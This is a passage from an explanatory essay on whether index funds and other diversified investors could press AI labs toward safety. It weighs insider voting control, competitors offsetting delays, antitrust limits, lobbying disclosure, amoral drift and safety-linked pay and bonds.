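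Investors would not need to go through the partner if they could influence the lab directly, but insiders are an obstacle there too. Tallarita studied 253 oil, gas and coal companies and estimated that those whose insiders held more than 5% of the shares made up two-thirds of the total. Among the leading US labs, the figure is effectively 100%. At OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, either founders can outvote everyone else or a foundation picks the board.

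The most popular AI governance proposal at Meta's May 2026 meeting got about 27% of the vote, according to UAO Research. If Mark Zuckerberg cast 60% of all votes and opposed the proposal, roughly two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. Outside investors at Meta may already want more caution about AI, but they can't impose it.

### What rivals would do

Even if the lab agreed to wait, a competitor might release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. In the case where an early release adds a 1% chance of an accident, waiting costs the fund $500 million and saves it an expected $3 billion if it removes the entire risk. If competitors' releases brought back more than 83% of that risk, the fund would lose money by waiting. If the competitor was less careful than the lab, waiting would make an accident more likely.

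The answer depends on this assumption. A fund that isn't sure whether the chance of an accident is 1% or 3% should prefer to wait in either case, but it gains nothing from waiting, even if the chance is 30%, if it expects a competitor to bring back all the risk.

Kahan and Rock make the same objection to Condon's example. BlackRock would end up worse off if other oil producers offset more than 35% of the benefit from Exxon's and Chevron's cuts. They cite one study's estimate that other producers replace around half of a cut in output. At that rate, BlackRock would lose nearly $1.5 billion instead of gaining $3.4 billion. Many of those producers are state-owned or too small for universal owners to influence, and American funds would have just as little influence over a Chinese AI lab.

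Competition can also make a diversified fund more cautious. Suppose the lab's extra $40 billion came entirely from customers it took from another lab, in which the fund indirectly owned an equal stake. The fund would then gain nothing from the early release. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an index fund already has little reason to care which of the two is ahead, and would be happy for both to slow down together.

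On the other hand, an early release might help companies throughout the economy. If releasing the model three months sooner raised the value of the whole market by 0.1%, the fund would gain $3 billion, enough to cancel out the expected loss from a 1% chance of an accident. An investor who expects AI to be that useful may sincerely vote for an earlier release.

Investor pressure is therefore most likely to help with measures that don't let competitors take business from the lab. Kahan and Rock give the example of an oil company that installs energy-efficient windows, which costs money but doesn't lead any other company to sell more oil. Better security, incident reports and visits from outside evaluators are similar, as long as they don't delay releases. These are also the measures funds can judge most easily.

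A long delay probably works only if every serious competitor also has to wait. Fund managers who asked all the labs to wait might break antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products can be illegal. In November 2022, five US senators similarly warned 51 law firms that their clients' climate initiatives might break antitrust law.

Investors can more safely ask governments to set rules for everyone. Gordon notes that US antitrust law doesn't stop companies from jointly lobbying the government, and Federated Hermes wants stewardship to include shaping policy. But Gordon doubts that fund managers have much power over politicians, since they can replace company directors but not legislators.

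Investors could at least find out what the companies they hold shares in are lobbying for. Condon reports that in 2018, 74 investors filed proposals at 14 companies with high emissions. The proposals asked how much each company spent on lobbying and singled out membership of groups that fought climate regulation. As long as Rule 14a-8 remains in force, a fund could ask Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet the same questions about their lobbying on AI laws. The fund wouldn't need to understand the models or persuade any lab to fall behind its competitors.

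Tallarita worries that people who trust index funds to solve a problem will be less willing to support regulation. Writing about OpenAI's 2023 crisis, he argued that even creative corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He thinks that if AI became uncontrollable, a careful board would be too late to shut it down.

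### The case for keeping investors out

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected investors to make their labs less safe. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and one subsidiary's agreement put its charitable purposes ahead of profit. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Fan and Nguyen, safety concerns also motivated the structure of xAI, which now belongs to a company that its founder controls.

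The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain how shareholders can push a company into behaving badly even if most of them don't want it to. Suppose someone offers a high price for a responsible company, planning to make more money by running it irresponsibly. Each small shareholder knows their own decision won't affect the outcome, so they may as well sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs cut corners before a bidder can, to make the company too expensive to buy. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Founders with special voting shares can prevent it by refusing to sell.

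*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the labs tried to limit the pressure for profit by weakening shareholders, but gave large stakes to employees and technology suppliers, who want profits just as much and can also cripple a lab by leaving or withholding computing power. OpenAI's board didn't answer to any shareholders when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and Microsoft still led it to reinstate him. The chapter acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative, and OpenAI's employees had reasons besides money to want Altman back. Still, it shows why taking votes away from investors may not remove the pressure for profit.

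Which investors a lab keeps out also matters. Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to disappoint and rely on one or two enormous successes, so they have reason to encourage big risks that a universal owner has reason to discourage.

Founders resemble venture capitalists more than universal owners in this respect, because most of their wealth is often in one company. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about $20 billion of its shares at the IPO price. Suppose the lab in the example was worth $1 trillion and an accident would make it worthless. A founder with no other wealth, who cared only about money, would want the early release if the chance of an accident was below about 4%, compared with 0.17% for the fund.

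Anthropic's founders may well care about safety far more than about money, and their refusal to give in to the Pentagon suggests they will accept some losses on principle. But outside shareholders who came to doubt the founders couldn't remove them.

Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Unaccountable guardians should worry investors who want more safety as much as those who want more profit, because a guardian can be too lax as well as too strict.

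Anthropic's trust shows how investor pressure could favor profit over safety. The company's lawyers have said that the trust agreement can be enforced in court by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. As the Harvard chapter notes, shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allow something dangerous and profitable.

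The chapter suggests tying employees' pay to safety instead of changing who votes. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had accidents. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust would need to judge the results, because a board under pressure to make money could set easy goals. Some harms might appear only long after employees had sold their shares.

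A lab could also borrow on terms that reward it for keeping its promises. With one kind of bond, the lab wouldn't have to repay the money if it met its social goals. Another would pay investors a low return but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, leaving the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The chapter's main doubt is whether anyone would buy these bonds, since private start-ups can't sell to the general public. Anthropic now can, but it has so much cash that it has little reason to try. OpenAI is still raising money, so a pension fund that cares about safety could offer to buy one of these bonds instead of shares.
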